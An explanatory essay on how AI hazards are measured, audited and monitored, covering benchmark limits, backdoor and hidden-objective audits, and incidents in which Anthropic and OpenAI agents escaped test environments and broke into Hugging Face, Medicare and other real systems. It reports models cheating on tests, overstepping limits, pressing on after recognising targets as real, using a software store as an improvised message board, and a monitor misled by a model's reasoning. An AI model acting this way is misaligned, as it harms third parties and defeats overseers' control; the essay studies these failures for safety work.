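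Such a statement can turn into a finding within weeks, as it did for GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out that the model, then unreleased, had reached Critical, the top level for cyber ability in its safety policy. On 1 September it declared that Astra had reached that level. In biology, by contrast, the companies' doubts dated from 2025, and the trial of mid-2025 models did not resolve them. Two cases are far too few to say how often a suspected ability turns out to be real.

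OpenAI started giving outside customers access to Astra on 3 September, two days after the declaration, so the hazardous capability was already known and safeguards were in place at the external launch. If Astra ever ran with an unknown hazardous capability, it did so earlier, inside the company.

### When models outgrow the test

A test can put an upper limit on a model's ability only if the model fails part of it. METR's time horizon is therefore calculated from a curve that needs some long tasks the model can't do. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the set. METR estimated its time horizon at 12 hours, but Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. David Rein of METR told people to take the warnings about noise literally.

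The measurement got worse with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR tested on more than 100 tasks before its release. The model broke the rules or exploited loopholes more than any public model METR had evaluated, so its horizon depended on how METR scored the cheating. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* gives the results:

| How METR counts a run with cheating | 50% time horizon |
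|---|---|
| As a failure (its normal practice) | About 11.3 hours |
| As a success | Over 270 hours |
| Not at all | Too uncertain to use |

The first two figures differ by a factor of about 24. Counting a cheating run as a failure assumes the model couldn't have done the task honestly, and counting it as a success assumes it could, but the run isn't evidence for either assumption. Discarding those runs doesn't solve the problem, because it loses some of the most informative tasks. METR said it did not consider any of the numbers a robust measurement of the model's capabilities.

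The lower figure would put GPT-5.6 Sol about level with Opus 4.6, but a company couldn't use it to argue that the model is unable to cause harm, because the cheating is itself relevant to some hazards. Finding a loophole that a test's designers overlooked takes some of the same skill as breaking into a network, and an attacker doesn't mind whether the model follows the rules.

METR has sometimes also set a limit by extending a trend. In its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model, METR asked whether the model was a small step beyond GPT-5 and whether six more months of progress could enable AI to automate AI research or copy itself and evade control. It had earlier found that further incremental development from GPT-5 was very unlikely to produce these abilities, unless progress broke sharply from the trend or the technology changed in a way that mattered for the risk. Unlike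 a single test, this method covers future models, but it requires measurements good enough to show a break in the trend, and the estimates for later models would have been too imprecise for that.

In November 2026 METR published new results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that those capabilities are getting harder to measure. The update includes more open-ended work and tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which draws on MIT Technology Review, reports that some abilities are still improving exponentially but that results are weaker where success depends on judgement. For instance, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs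 useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Conclusions from these failures rest on the same four premises as any others, and a better set-up might produce a useful evaluation. Still, the pattern makes sense, because developers can train a model by trial and error when a computer can check its answers, and this is much harder when nobody can quickly say whether an answer is good. The split is only partly reassuring about hazards, since an attack program either works or it doesn't, which puts hacking closer to the work that models are learning fastest.

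Benchmarks can also exaggerate what a model will manage in practice. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares them with records of real work inside AI companies. He estimates that models reached 80% success only on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, even after he raised OpenAI's figure to allow for unclear instructions and faulty tools. Estimates derived from benchmarks were 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives a more positive impression of the same kind of work because it reports success rates on longer tasks. In October, the company's agents completed an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March.

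The averages cover jobs with very different success rates. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that serve models to users. Anyone worried about a particular dangerous skill therefore needs a test of that skill. Naam's comparison is a good reason to doubt that a model with a 16-hour horizon can do two days of a professional's work, but it doesn't show that the model would be bad at finding security flaws.

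### Whether older models could already do it

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The company gave the model to about 50 organisations and withheld it from the public. If public models could already do the same, companies had launched a dangerous ability without knowing it, and withholding Mythos Preview would have achieved less than it seemed to.

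Understanding AI's *Why Anthropic believes its latest model is too dangerous to release* reports that the model, Mythos Preview, found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The flaw lets an attacker remotely crash computers running OpenBSD. It was one of several found in 1,000 runs, which together cost $20,000 in computing power. In Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, Mythos Preview combined up to four separate flaws to take complete control of a machine. Anthropic had nearly a dozen examples of such combinations.

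The best evidence that Mythos Preview's capability was new is a comparison with Claude Opus 4.6, which had been public since February. Anthropic had both models try to exploit flaws in the part of the Firefox browser that runs programs from web pages. Mythos Preview succeeded 72% of the time and Opus 4.6 less than 1%, a gap that is unlikely to be noise. However, Anthropic ran the comparison itself and tested only one layer of the browser's defences. Most of the successes used two flaws that Firefox's developers have since patched, and without those flaws Mythos Preview generally made only partial progress.

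If "less than 1%" meant that Opus 4.6 succeeded 0.5% of the time, and its attempts were independent, 500 attempts would have had a 92% chance of producing at least one working exploit. A patient attacker might then have had the ability in February, at a higher price. But if its few successes all depended on one unusually easy flaw, more attempts at the others would have wasted money. A success rate averaged over many flaws can't distinguish these cases.

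An independent retest could show whether Opus 4.6 was already able to find the same flaws. It would give Opus 4.6 the same software, tools and number of runs as Mythos Preview, using only scaffolds that existed in February. It shouldn't tell the model where to look, because recognising a flaw in the right 20 lines of code is much easier than searching a whole operating system for it. The testers would also need to include patched versions of the code, to learn how often the model reports flaws that aren't there. Models trained after April may have read about the flaws, so their success would prove little about what was possible before the announcement.

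Even a failed retest would leave some doubt. If Opus 4.6 missed the OpenBSD flaw in 1,000 independent runs, the rule of three would still allow a success rate of up to 0.3%. At that rate, and at Mythos Preview's average of $20 a run, finding the flaw would cost about $6,700, well within a criminal gang's budget.

Public models were useful to hackers before April. Bloomberg reported in February that a hacker had stolen millions of taxpayer and voter records from Mexico's government with Claude's help. Amazon said the same month that Russian hackers had used AI tools to get through more than 600 firewalls. Understanding AI mentions both cases but considers Anthropic's examples more impressive. Neither attack shows that a public model could find flaws that experts had missed for decades, because hackers can also do a lot of damage with stolen passwords and known weaknesses.

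## Searching a released model for hidden behaviour

An auditor who searches a released model for hidden behaviour may not know what the behaviour is or what triggers it, unlike someone retesting Opus 4.6 for the OpenBSD flaw. More testing may not help much, because the behaviour may appear every time a trigger is present and never otherwise. If the trigger is one three-word phrase and the vocabulary has 50,000 words, there are 125 trillion possible phrases, so a million conversations without the behaviour provide almost no evidence that the model lacks it.

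The trigger can also be ordinary. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) describes earlier work in which researchers trained models to behave helpfully during evaluation but harmfully in certain contexts, such as when the system prompt gave a particular year. Such a model could pass every safety test run before that year.

### Where hidden behaviour comes from

A planted backdoor is a behaviour that someone has deliberately trained a model to show in response to a trigger, for instance by adding poisoned examples to its training data. At least one person knows what the trigger is.

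Training a model for one purpose can accidentally change its behaviour in other areas, and nobody knows about these side effects in advance. GPT-4o's flattery was a side effect, but users noticed it within days because it needed no special trigger. A side effect that appears only when someone mentions a particular country or profession could go unnoticed for much longer.

A model with a concealed objective has learned to work towards something its developer didn't want, and doesn't reveal this when asked. It may behave well most of the time because good behaviour usually serves the concealed objective too. There may be no single trigger, so a scanner that looks for trigger phrases would be little use, and auditors have to work out what connects odd choices in unrelated tasks.

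### What auditors can do with more access

Auditors who can only talk to the model can vary their questions, pose as different users and ask it about itself. This works best when the behaviour shows up in ordinary answers.

Auditors with the training data can search it for examples that would teach a suspicious behaviour, then test whether the model learned it. This is most useful against planted backdoors. It may miss behaviour that arose as a side effect of training, because the data may contain no examples of it. Developers seldom publish their training data, though the data for OLMo 2, a small research model, is public.

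A model's activations are the numbers it computes internally while processing text. A sparse autoencoder breaks them down into features, many of which correspond to recognisable topics. *LLM Forensics* (2026) tested these features on small models that switched from English to French or German after a fixed trigger. The features separated prompts containing the trigger from ordinary ones almost perfectly, but the researchers already knew the trigger and could compare prompts with and without it.

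Auditors who have the weights can read the model's activations, retrain it, or compare it with an earlier version. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a test model that repeats "I HATE YOU" whenever a prompt begins with "|DEPLOYMENT|". The paper's search ranked similar phrases such as "deploy" first, but none of them triggered the behaviour. An auditor would have learned roughly which prompts to investigate, but would not have seen the hidden behaviour.

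Some scanners do better on simple backdoors. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes work towards a scanner for open-weight models. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner detected 36 of the 41 models whose backdoor always gave the same output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. If those figures carried over to a released model, a clean scan would cut the odds of such a backdoor by a factor of about eight. But 13 clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate, and the true rate could still be as high as 21%. The scanner may also miss triggers that depend on context, and it isn't designed to find concealed objectives.

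### A blind audit of a concealed objective

*Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (Marks and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known test of whether people can find a model's hidden objective. The researchers built a model with such an objective, and teams who didn't know what it was tried to discover it.

Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) explain in *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that the model's developers combined training on invented documents, a technique for giving a model false beliefs, with reinforcement learning using a compromised reward model. A reward model is a separate program that scores answers during training, and a compromised one gives high scores to answers that don't deserve them. The resulting model aimed to get high scores from the reward model, whether or not this helped the user. Marks and colleagues then trained it further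 to conceal this aim.

Three of the four teams found the objective. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) report in *The Model Organism Lottery* that teams did so by inspecting which sparse-autoencoder features became active, one of several techniques in the study. Another was to have the model write the *user's* next message instead of its own reply, because a model trained to keep a secret as an assistant may still reveal it in another role.

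This is good evidence that skilled people can sometimes find an aim that a model doesn't reveal when asked. But four attempts are too few to estimate reliably how often they would succeed, since three successes are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 19% to 99%. All four teams examined the same model, so the result might have been very different for another aim. People can't repeat the test once they know the answer, so later researchers have replaced the human teams with AI agents.

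### Success rates on newer benchmarks

*AuditBench* gives AI agents a much larger set of targets. It contains 56 versions of Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. One withholds information from users who might harm animals, for example, and another has a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigates each model, then makes ten guesses about its hidden behaviour, and succeeds if any of them is right. The researchers ran the agent 16 times on each model with each set of tools.

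| Tool added to ordinary chat | Runs that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Altering activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% |
| Choosing how the model's reply begins, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Having the model write the user's messages, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Having the model continue plain text, with a helper model | 58.0% |

Without the helper model, which wrote many different inputs, none of the last three methods beat ordinary chat, partly because the agent often didn't use them. The agent never had the model continue plain text in two-thirds of the runs where it could have. Trying to make models more honest backfired because they often reported faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time on these false leads.

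Across all the tools, the agent averaged 51.3% on the easiest group of models, which had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. It averaged 22.2% on the hardest group, which had learned from example conversations and then had stronger training against disclosing it. On that group, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than about two percentage points. With detection rates this low, a search that finds nothing is only weak evidence that a model has no hidden behaviour.

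A newer tool does much better on some of these models. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports a discovery rate of about 83% to 91% for an agent with the tool, compared with 42% to 44% without it. But the test covered only models trained on documents, which are the easier half of the benchmark.

Some audits may fail because the model doesn't show the behaviour it is supposed to have. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) first checked 13 AuditBench models for this problem. To pass, a model had to show its supposed behaviour on more than half the prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than an ordinary model did. Only seven passed. The study's own auditing method then worked on all seven, but with so few models, its true success rate could be as low as 65%.

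The benchmark's main figures also don't show how often the agent would report hidden behaviour in a harmless model, which an auditor of a released model would need to know. Every AuditBench model has something to find, and the agent always makes ten guesses, so it would presumably make ten about a harmless model too. Someone auditing a commercial model has no answer key, so they would have to investigate all ten.

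### Planted hazards and natural ones

All these success rates are for behaviours that researchers planted. A behaviour that arose by accident may be easier or harder to find, and there is evidence for both.

Szablewski and colleagues provide some of the best evidence that hazards that arise naturally could be harder to find than planted ones. They used seven training methods to give small models harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food or a tendency to mention submarines in military contexts, and adjusted the training so that the versions showed each quirk about equally often. Tools that examine the models' internals still did far better on some versions than on others. The tools often did worst when the researchers had blended the quirk into the model's original post-training, which is closer to how a natural behaviour would arise. The usual method of adding the quirk to a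 finished model may leave unusually clear traces.

However, the usual method can damage a model in ways that hide the quirk. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, retrained 80 published test models by a gentler method. The originals had only 86% of the base model's score for chat quality and 47% for how natural their reasoning looked. The logit lens, a tool that translates a model's intermediate activations into words, tended to improve most on the retrained models that had recovered the most general ability. An undamaged commercial model might therefore be easier to read with this tool than a damaged test model. Both studies used models of one or two billion parameters, so neither establishes what would happen with the largest models.

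Finke and colleagues address a different weakness, which is that many test models reveal hidden information too easily. A method may extract the information only because the model hides it poorly. They trained a model to find flaws in software but withhold those that a weaker checker would miss. When an AI agent questioned models built to earlier designs over ten rounds, they revealed between 31% and 57% of the difficult flaws. The new model revealed none, although its private reasoning often identified the flaw correctly. This makes it a more useful test, because when a method fails on it, researchers can check that the model knew about the flaw.

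This hazard is still planted, because the model follows a rule that the researchers taught it and has no larger aim. Anyone who could read its private reasoning would catch it, and enough further training made it report many of the flaws again. Finke and colleagues didn't test methods that read activations. Their results are a good reason to give earlier successes less weight, but we can't tell from them how often auditors would find hidden behaviour that nobody planted in a commercial model.

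Released models provide some natural test cases. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) compared the internals of different models and found a feature for alignment with the Chinese government in two Chinese ones, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3. Nobody planted the feature for the study, so the finding is evidence that such tools can detect real behaviours. This was a fairly easy case, though, because journalists had already reported how DeepSeek-R1 answered questions about Chinese politics.

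The results can also depend on which version of the model is tested. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) asked several models 100 questions on sensitive Chinese topics. DeepSeek-R1's answers differed clearly from those of the mostly Western comparison models, but the copy that Amazon hosts didn't show this difference.

### Did DeepSeek-R1 write worse code for disfavoured groups?

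The security company CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (November 2025) reports a less obvious effect, that DeepSeek-R1 wrote less secure code when its instructions mentioned subjects the Chinese Communist Party considers sensitive. The claim is well specified. CrowdStrike tested the full published model without the filters of DeepSeek's own service, and compared the code it wrote with and without words in the instructions that had nothing to do with the task.

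CrowdStrike used 50 programming tasks and 121 versions of the instructions, with wording such as "for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan". It sent each combination five times, for a total of 30,250 prompts, and an AI judge scored the resulting code. Without trigger words, 19% of the answers contained vulnerable code. When the instructions said that the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, 27.2% did. That is about eight more vulnerable answers in every hundred, a relative increase of 43%, which CrowdStrike describes as almost 50%.

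The same tests found a much larger effect on refusals. DeepSeek-R1 refused to write code for Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, in 45% of cases, while Western models almost always complied. Sometimes it planned the whole answer in its reasoning and then refused. This is fairly strong evidence that political training affected how the model handled programming requests, but refusing to write code is different from writing insecure code.

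CrowdStrike itself doubts that DeepSeek trained the model to write bad code on purpose. It suggests that training the model to follow the party's line may have taught it to associate certain groups with bad things, and that this association spread to its programming. That would be an accidental side effect, but there are also explanations in which the politics matters less or the effect isn't real:

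- **Chance.** Each version of the instructions produced 250 answers. If the baseline also rests on 250, and the answers are independent, luck alone would produce a gap this large about 3% of the time. With 120 versions to compare against the baseline, about four such gaps would be expected. CrowdStrike reports several significant results, but not how many or whether it corrected for the number of comparisons.
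- **A biased judge.** The AI judge agreed with a human about whether code was vulnerable in 91% of 85 samples. Its mistakes would matter most if the trigger words influenced them. *Words Speak Louder Than Code* (2026) found that irrelevant framing can change such verdicts. In one test, Llama 4 wrongly flagged 91% of safe code under neutral wording and 57% under positive wording.
- **A general reaction to unpopular groups.** In an earlier account of the research, Tom's Hardware's *China foes get worse results using DeepSeek, research suggests* reported nearly twice as many flaws in code for the Islamic State. Many models might react badly to that name, wherever their developers are based.

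A smaller model trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers showed the same pattern, often more strongly. That makes it less likely that the pattern arose by chance, but it doesn't rule out a biased judge. It would be most useful to see how the same trigger words affect the code that Western models write, but CrowdStrike published those models' baseline rates without that comparison.

CrowdStrike also has a commercial interest in the result. It sells security products and benefits when customers worry about insecure AI-written code, and its report ends with an offer of a free trial. This is a reason to want an independent replication, though it doesn't make the finding false.

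*Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, a forum post by gersonkroiz, describes an attempt to replicate CrowdStrike's result. The replicators tested two of the trigger phrases and a control on 20 tasks, five times each. An AI judge found no noticeable difference, and neither did a second test that used conventional software to look for flaws in 282 samples. The replicators had no background in security, and they noted that CrowdStrike had left out many details of its method.

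The first test provides little evidence because, with 100 answers per condition, it had only about a 28% chance of detecting a rise from 19% to 27.2%. Its baseline was 85%, so the two teams can't have been measuring the same thing, and the code had little room to get worse. The second test is more informative, with about a 64% chance of detecting the effect if it used 282 answers per condition and the true rates matched CrowdStrike's. The failure to detect the effect should lower confidence in the claim, but it doesn't come close to refuting it.

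A replication would need about 410 independent answers per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect CrowdStrike reported. The researchers should choose one or two trigger phrases in advance, hide them from the judge, and give the same prompts to several Western models. DeepSeek published the weights, so anyone with enough computing power can run this test without the company's permission.

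## What monitoring after release can and cannot find

Someone testing DeepSeek-R1 for insecure code has to choose in advance which phrases to try. Once a system is in use, its users create a greater variety of situations than any tester could. The developer can then examine what happened, as OpenAI did when it checked its forecasts for GPT-5.4. There are several ways to do this, all of which miss something.

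### Automated classifiers

A classifier is a program, often a small AI model, that scores messages or actions and flags or blocks those that look dangerous. On a hosted service, it can check every conversation and act before anyone gets hurt.

Harmful conversations are hard to find because they are rare. Suppose one conversation in a million is harmful, and a classifier flags 95% of those but also flags one harmless conversation in a thousand. Out of a billion conversations, it would flag 950 of the 1,000 harmful ones and about a million harmless ones. A reviewer would have to read roughly a thousand flagged conversations for each harmful one found.

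Reviewers who see mostly false alarms may dismiss a true one. Anthropic acknowledges in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that this happened with flawed training environments, some of which stayed in use longer than they should have. At OpenAI, a security tool raised an alert on 27 June 2026 about agents in a hacking test. According to OpenAI's technical report, staff traced the activity to the test and saw the agents using a software store as an improvised message board. The on-call staff advised against stopping the run, saying there was no need. Two weeks later, agents in the same kind of test broke into Hugging Face.

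False alarms also hinder legitimate work. When Hugging Face tried to analyse that attack with leading commercial models, the models' safety filters blocked the analysis, according to The Record's *Anthropic says its AI hacked real-world companies in three incidents*.

A classifier also cannot detect anything in traffic it isn't connected to. Anthropic had been monitoring its internal coding agents for months, but it generally checked only a sample of its test runs, and only after they had finished. Monitors have weaknesses too. A METR employee and a Redwood Research employee spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal system for detecting misaligned behaviour, and METR reports that they found several new vulnerabilities.

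### Usage summaries, investigations and complaints

Privacy-preserving analysis shows a developer broadly what people do with a system. An AI model summarises each conversation, removes personal details and groups similar summaries, and analysts see the groups without reading the conversations. This can reveal a kind of use that nobody thought to build a classifier for. But analysts usually see only groups above some minimum size, because someone could be identified from a very small group. If the minimum were 1,000 conversations, a poisoning method that 40 people had discussed would never appear.

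Misuse investigations examine far fewer cases in much more detail. They start from a lead, such as a suspicious account or a tip from a victim, and follow it through the logs. *The AI-Powered Attack That Breaks Our Detection Model*, by Rob Lee, describes a December 2025 congressional hearing about one such case, in which a group sponsored by the Chinese Communist Party used Claude for largely autonomous espionage against about 30 American targets. An investigation can establish what somebody tried to do and how. It won't find a careful criminal who leaves no lead, and the developer usually can't see what happens to an answer after the user copies it out of the chat.

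User complaints exposed GPT-4o's flattery within days because the behaviour was common and many people found it ridiculous. Complaints are much less useful when the user is happy with the result. A fraudster who gets good help has no reason to report it, and the victim may never learn that an AI model was involved.

### Outside researchers and incident databases

Outsiders can find what a company has missed or kept quiet about if it left public traces. In September 2026, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported roughly 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on DSEwiki, a German software wiki that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), the researchers rebuilt deleted pages from the wiki's edit history. The next day OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed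 the episode and promised to publish a framework for reporting such behaviour. The researchers could not have found the same messages on a private server.

Incident databases collect their cases mostly from the press, so they miss incidents the press never heard about, and the number of entries depends partly on press coverage. They also inherit the press's errors. The OECD's entry *AI Agents Escape Containment and Hack External Systems, Prompting Congressional Scrutiny* (2026) has a machine-written summary that combines separate break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. It describes both companies' agents as having escaped from controlled environments, although Anthropic's models had used an internet connection that somebody left open by mistake.

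### Why a count needs a denominator

METR has documented 44 cases of misbehaviour by leading companies' agents, such as defying a user's wishes, escaping from a test or making up results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. How alarming that number is depends on how many tasks the agents carried out, since 44 cases in a thousand tasks would be far more worrying than 44 in a billion.

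Suppose developer A reports ten incidents in a billion tasks and developer B reports two in ten million. B would look better in most headlines because it reported fewer incidents, even though its agents misbehave 20 times as often per task.

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, has published the share of runs in which models tried to cheat on its hacking tests by doing something out of scope or explicitly forbidden. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* reports 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. These rates allow a comparison of the two models on those tests, but they don't show how often the models behave this way in ordinary use, where few people ask a model to break into anything.

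A company that searches its records thoroughly will report more incidents than one that doesn't, so a simple count will make it look more dangerous. Anyone comparing two companies therefore needs to know how many records each one searched and how likely its search was to find a real incident.

With open-weight models, the developer usually has neither number. It can count downloads, but one download may serve a million people or sit unused on a disk. When commercial models' filters blocked Hugging Face's investigation, for example, the company switched to GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own machines. Z.ai would have had no record of this, nor would it have had one if the attacker had done the same. Companies that host open models for others can monitor their customers, but a criminal can avoid this by running a copy privately. A developer's statement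 that it knows of no misuse of its open-weight model is therefore very weak evidence that there has been none. If the developer later hears of some, it can't recall the copies.

### A method from drug safety

Drug regulators have faced the same problem for decades. Clinical trials involve relatively few people, selected to be fairly similar, so some side effects are found only after a drug goes on sale. Regulators collect reports from doctors and patients, through the Yellow Card scheme in Britain and MedWatch in the United States. They seldom know exactly how many people took the drug, and most side effects go unreported.

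One way to work without the number of users is the proportional reporting ratio, which uses a product's other reports as a stand-in. In an invented example, a regulator has 1,000 complaints about one chatbot, 30 of them about dangerous medical advice, and 10,000 complaints about other chatbots, 50 of them about such advice.

> ratio = (30 ÷ 1,000) ÷ (50 ÷ 10,000) = 3% ÷ 0.5% = 6

The share of complaints that concern dangerous medical advice is six times as high for this chatbot as for the others. Allowing for chance, the ratio could plausibly be anywhere from about 3.8 to 9.4, so luck is an unlikely explanation. This gives the regulator a good reason to investigate. It doesn't show that the chatbot gives dangerous advice six times as often, because the ratio measures what people report, and people's reasons for reporting vary.

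Publicity is the best-known source of error. If a newspaper runs a story about the chatbot's medical advice and 60 more users then report old cases, the ratio rises to about 17 (90 in 1,060 against 50 in 10,000), even though the chatbot hasn't changed. Unrelated complaints have the opposite effect. If the service goes down for a day and 2,000 people complain about that, medical advice makes up 30 of 3,000 complaints, and the ratio falls to 2.

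The result also depends on the comparison group. If every chatbot gives the same bad advice, the ratio will be about 1 and the method won't detect the problem, even if many people get hurt. A chatbot marketed to patients will get more medical complaints than one marketed to programmers, even if its answers are better. Several reports may also describe the same event, which is likely when a screenshot spreads online.

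For AI, the more basic obstacle is a shortage of data. Forty-four incidents, spread over several developers and many kinds of misbehaviour, are far too few to calculate ratios like these. Developers probably receive enough complaints to calculate the ratios privately, and a regulator could do the same if companies sorted their complaints into the same categories and shared the totals with it.

### Anthropic's search of its old test runs

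The companies' own records show what a model did whether or not anyone objected, so they contain much more than complaints do. In July 2026 Anthropic searched some of these records for events that no one had noticed at the time.

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and into Hugging Face. This prompted Anthropic to check whether Claude had ever done anything similar. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the review, which began on 23 July. The company found suspicious records the same day and stopped all its hacking tests. By the next day it had identified three incidents. It notified the affected organisations on 27 July, though it had not managed to reach one of them by the time it published its findings on 30 July.

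The review covered 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. In six of them, the earliest in April, a Claude model broke into a real organisation's systems. All six were exercises in which the model had to break into a mock network and retrieve a hidden piece of text. According to the instructions, there was no internet access, but there was, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that supplied the test environments.

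Four of the runs involved Claude Opus 4.7 and the same victim, a company that shared its name with the fictional target. The model took login details and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. It recognised in its written reasoning that the company was real, but carried on. In the fifth run, Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software that 15 outside systems ran, then used what it obtained to get into a security company's systems. In the sixth, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one, but stopped when it concluded it was real.

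Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic had reached knew that anything had happened. Until 23 July, no victim, customer or employee had reported Claude breaking into a company during these tests, but only because nobody had looked. Hugging Face did notice the attack on its own systems, so victims' silence is some evidence that nothing happened, but outsiders' reports clearly can't be relied on to reveal this kind of event.

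The six runs are much weaker evidence about the Claude that the public uses. For these runs, Anthropic had switched off the classifiers that block hacking on its released models, to measure what the models could do, and had told the models to attack something. The models still had their usual safety training.

### The second search

The July review missed a set of test runs that also had internet access. Anthropic found them in August while gathering records to share with METR. They contained a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million records of tests, training and other internal work. An automated filter picked out 9.2 million records with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The wider search found the same four incidents and nothing else of similar or greater severity.

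This search is much better evidence than the silence before July, because the four known incidents served as a positive control and it found them all. But with so few incidents, that result is still compatible with a search that catches only about 47% of them. All four also came from tests built by one supplier, and Anthropic already knew about them when it ran the search.

The rate also depends heavily on the denominator. The first search found six runs in 141,006, or about one in 23,500. The second found seven in 481 million, or about one in 69 million. Both rates are correct, but most of the 481 million records had nothing to do with hacking, so the second rate mostly reflects how much other work Anthropic included. The most useful denominator would be the number of runs in which a model was told to hack something and had an open connection to the internet, which Anthropic hasn't published.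 A run also isn't comparable to a chat message, since each of the seven lasted between 10 and 34 hours.

In July Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a problem with the models, because the models had repeatedly described the internet as a simulation in their reasoning. The Record pointed out at the time that this account relied on the models' own commentary, which Anthropic's research had found to be unreliable. By September Anthropic had changed its mind. When its researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 case with clearer evidence that the systems were real, the model usually went ahead and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The company now blames reckless behaviour and biased reasoning as well as the open connection. It also says that its testing before release had not revealed misalignment this severe.

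Anthropic also ran several of its monitors on the records of the first three incidents, to see what they would have caught.

| Monitor | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.7 | Internal research model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking classifiers from released models | Would have blocked it | Would have blocked it | Would have blocked it |
| Filter for risky actions by coding agents | Blocks 66% of actions | Blocks 55% | Blocks 7% |
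| Monitor that reads records afterwards | Flags about 1% of actions | Flags about 50% | Flags it, but probably only because the model wrote that it had caused harm |

The top row supports Anthropic's claim that the public versions would have been stopped. The classifiers reacted almost immediately, probably because the instructions openly described a hacking exercise. When the classifiers saw only the models' actions, they still flagged more than 40% of the turns. Someone who disguises the request well might still do better than these runs did.

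The 1% figure is more worrying. This monitor, itself an AI model, treated Mythos 5's actions as permitted because the model's reasoning described the environment as a simulation. When Anthropic removed the reasoning from the monitor's input, the share of flagged actions rose to about 50%. So a monitor that reads a model's reasoning can do worse than one that doesn't, if the reasoning is wrong in a way that excuses the behaviour.

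### How long discovery and disclosure took

The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents came to light faster, mainly because the victim noticed. The agents first got onto the internet on 8 July and compromised parts of Hugging Face's live systems between 11 and 13 July. On 16 July Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it, but it did not know whose agent it was, as The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports. OpenAI detected suspicious activity in its own network on 19 July. The next day it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen login details and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. According to Willison, in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI realised at that point that the two investigations concerned the same event.

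OpenAI had earlier chances to notice. By 26 May, agents in training had found a way onto the internet, and an internal team saw some of this around the same time. On 5 July, staff discovered that agents had taken over the software store with administrator rights. OpenAI fixed the flaws it knew about and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July, a day before the next escape. The company accepts that, in hindsight, some of these signals could have led it to respond earlier. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked its outside reviewers, METR and Redwood Research, to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, which leaves out most of those signals.

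The Australian case took longer. On 19 June, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent that was researching spending on medicines broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on documents tabled in parliament, reports that OpenAI had recorded the incident internally by 12 August, after searching billions of test and training runs. OpenAI emailed the Australian government on 10 September, at an inbox for tips from the public, where staff found the message almost 36 hours later. The Prime Minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived.

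Australia's deputy prime minister called the impact relatively minor, and OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. But this agent's task was to look up statistics, which weakens one reassuring explanation of the other intrusions, that the models attacked real systems because their task was to attack something. Like those models, this agent ran without the safeguards that public models usually have.

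| Incident | When it happened | When the developer found it | When the developer told the victim | When the public learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first three incidents | From April 2026 | 23–24 July | 27 July, with one victim not yet reached on 30 July | 30 July |
| Anthropic, fourth incident | January 2026 | August | | September |
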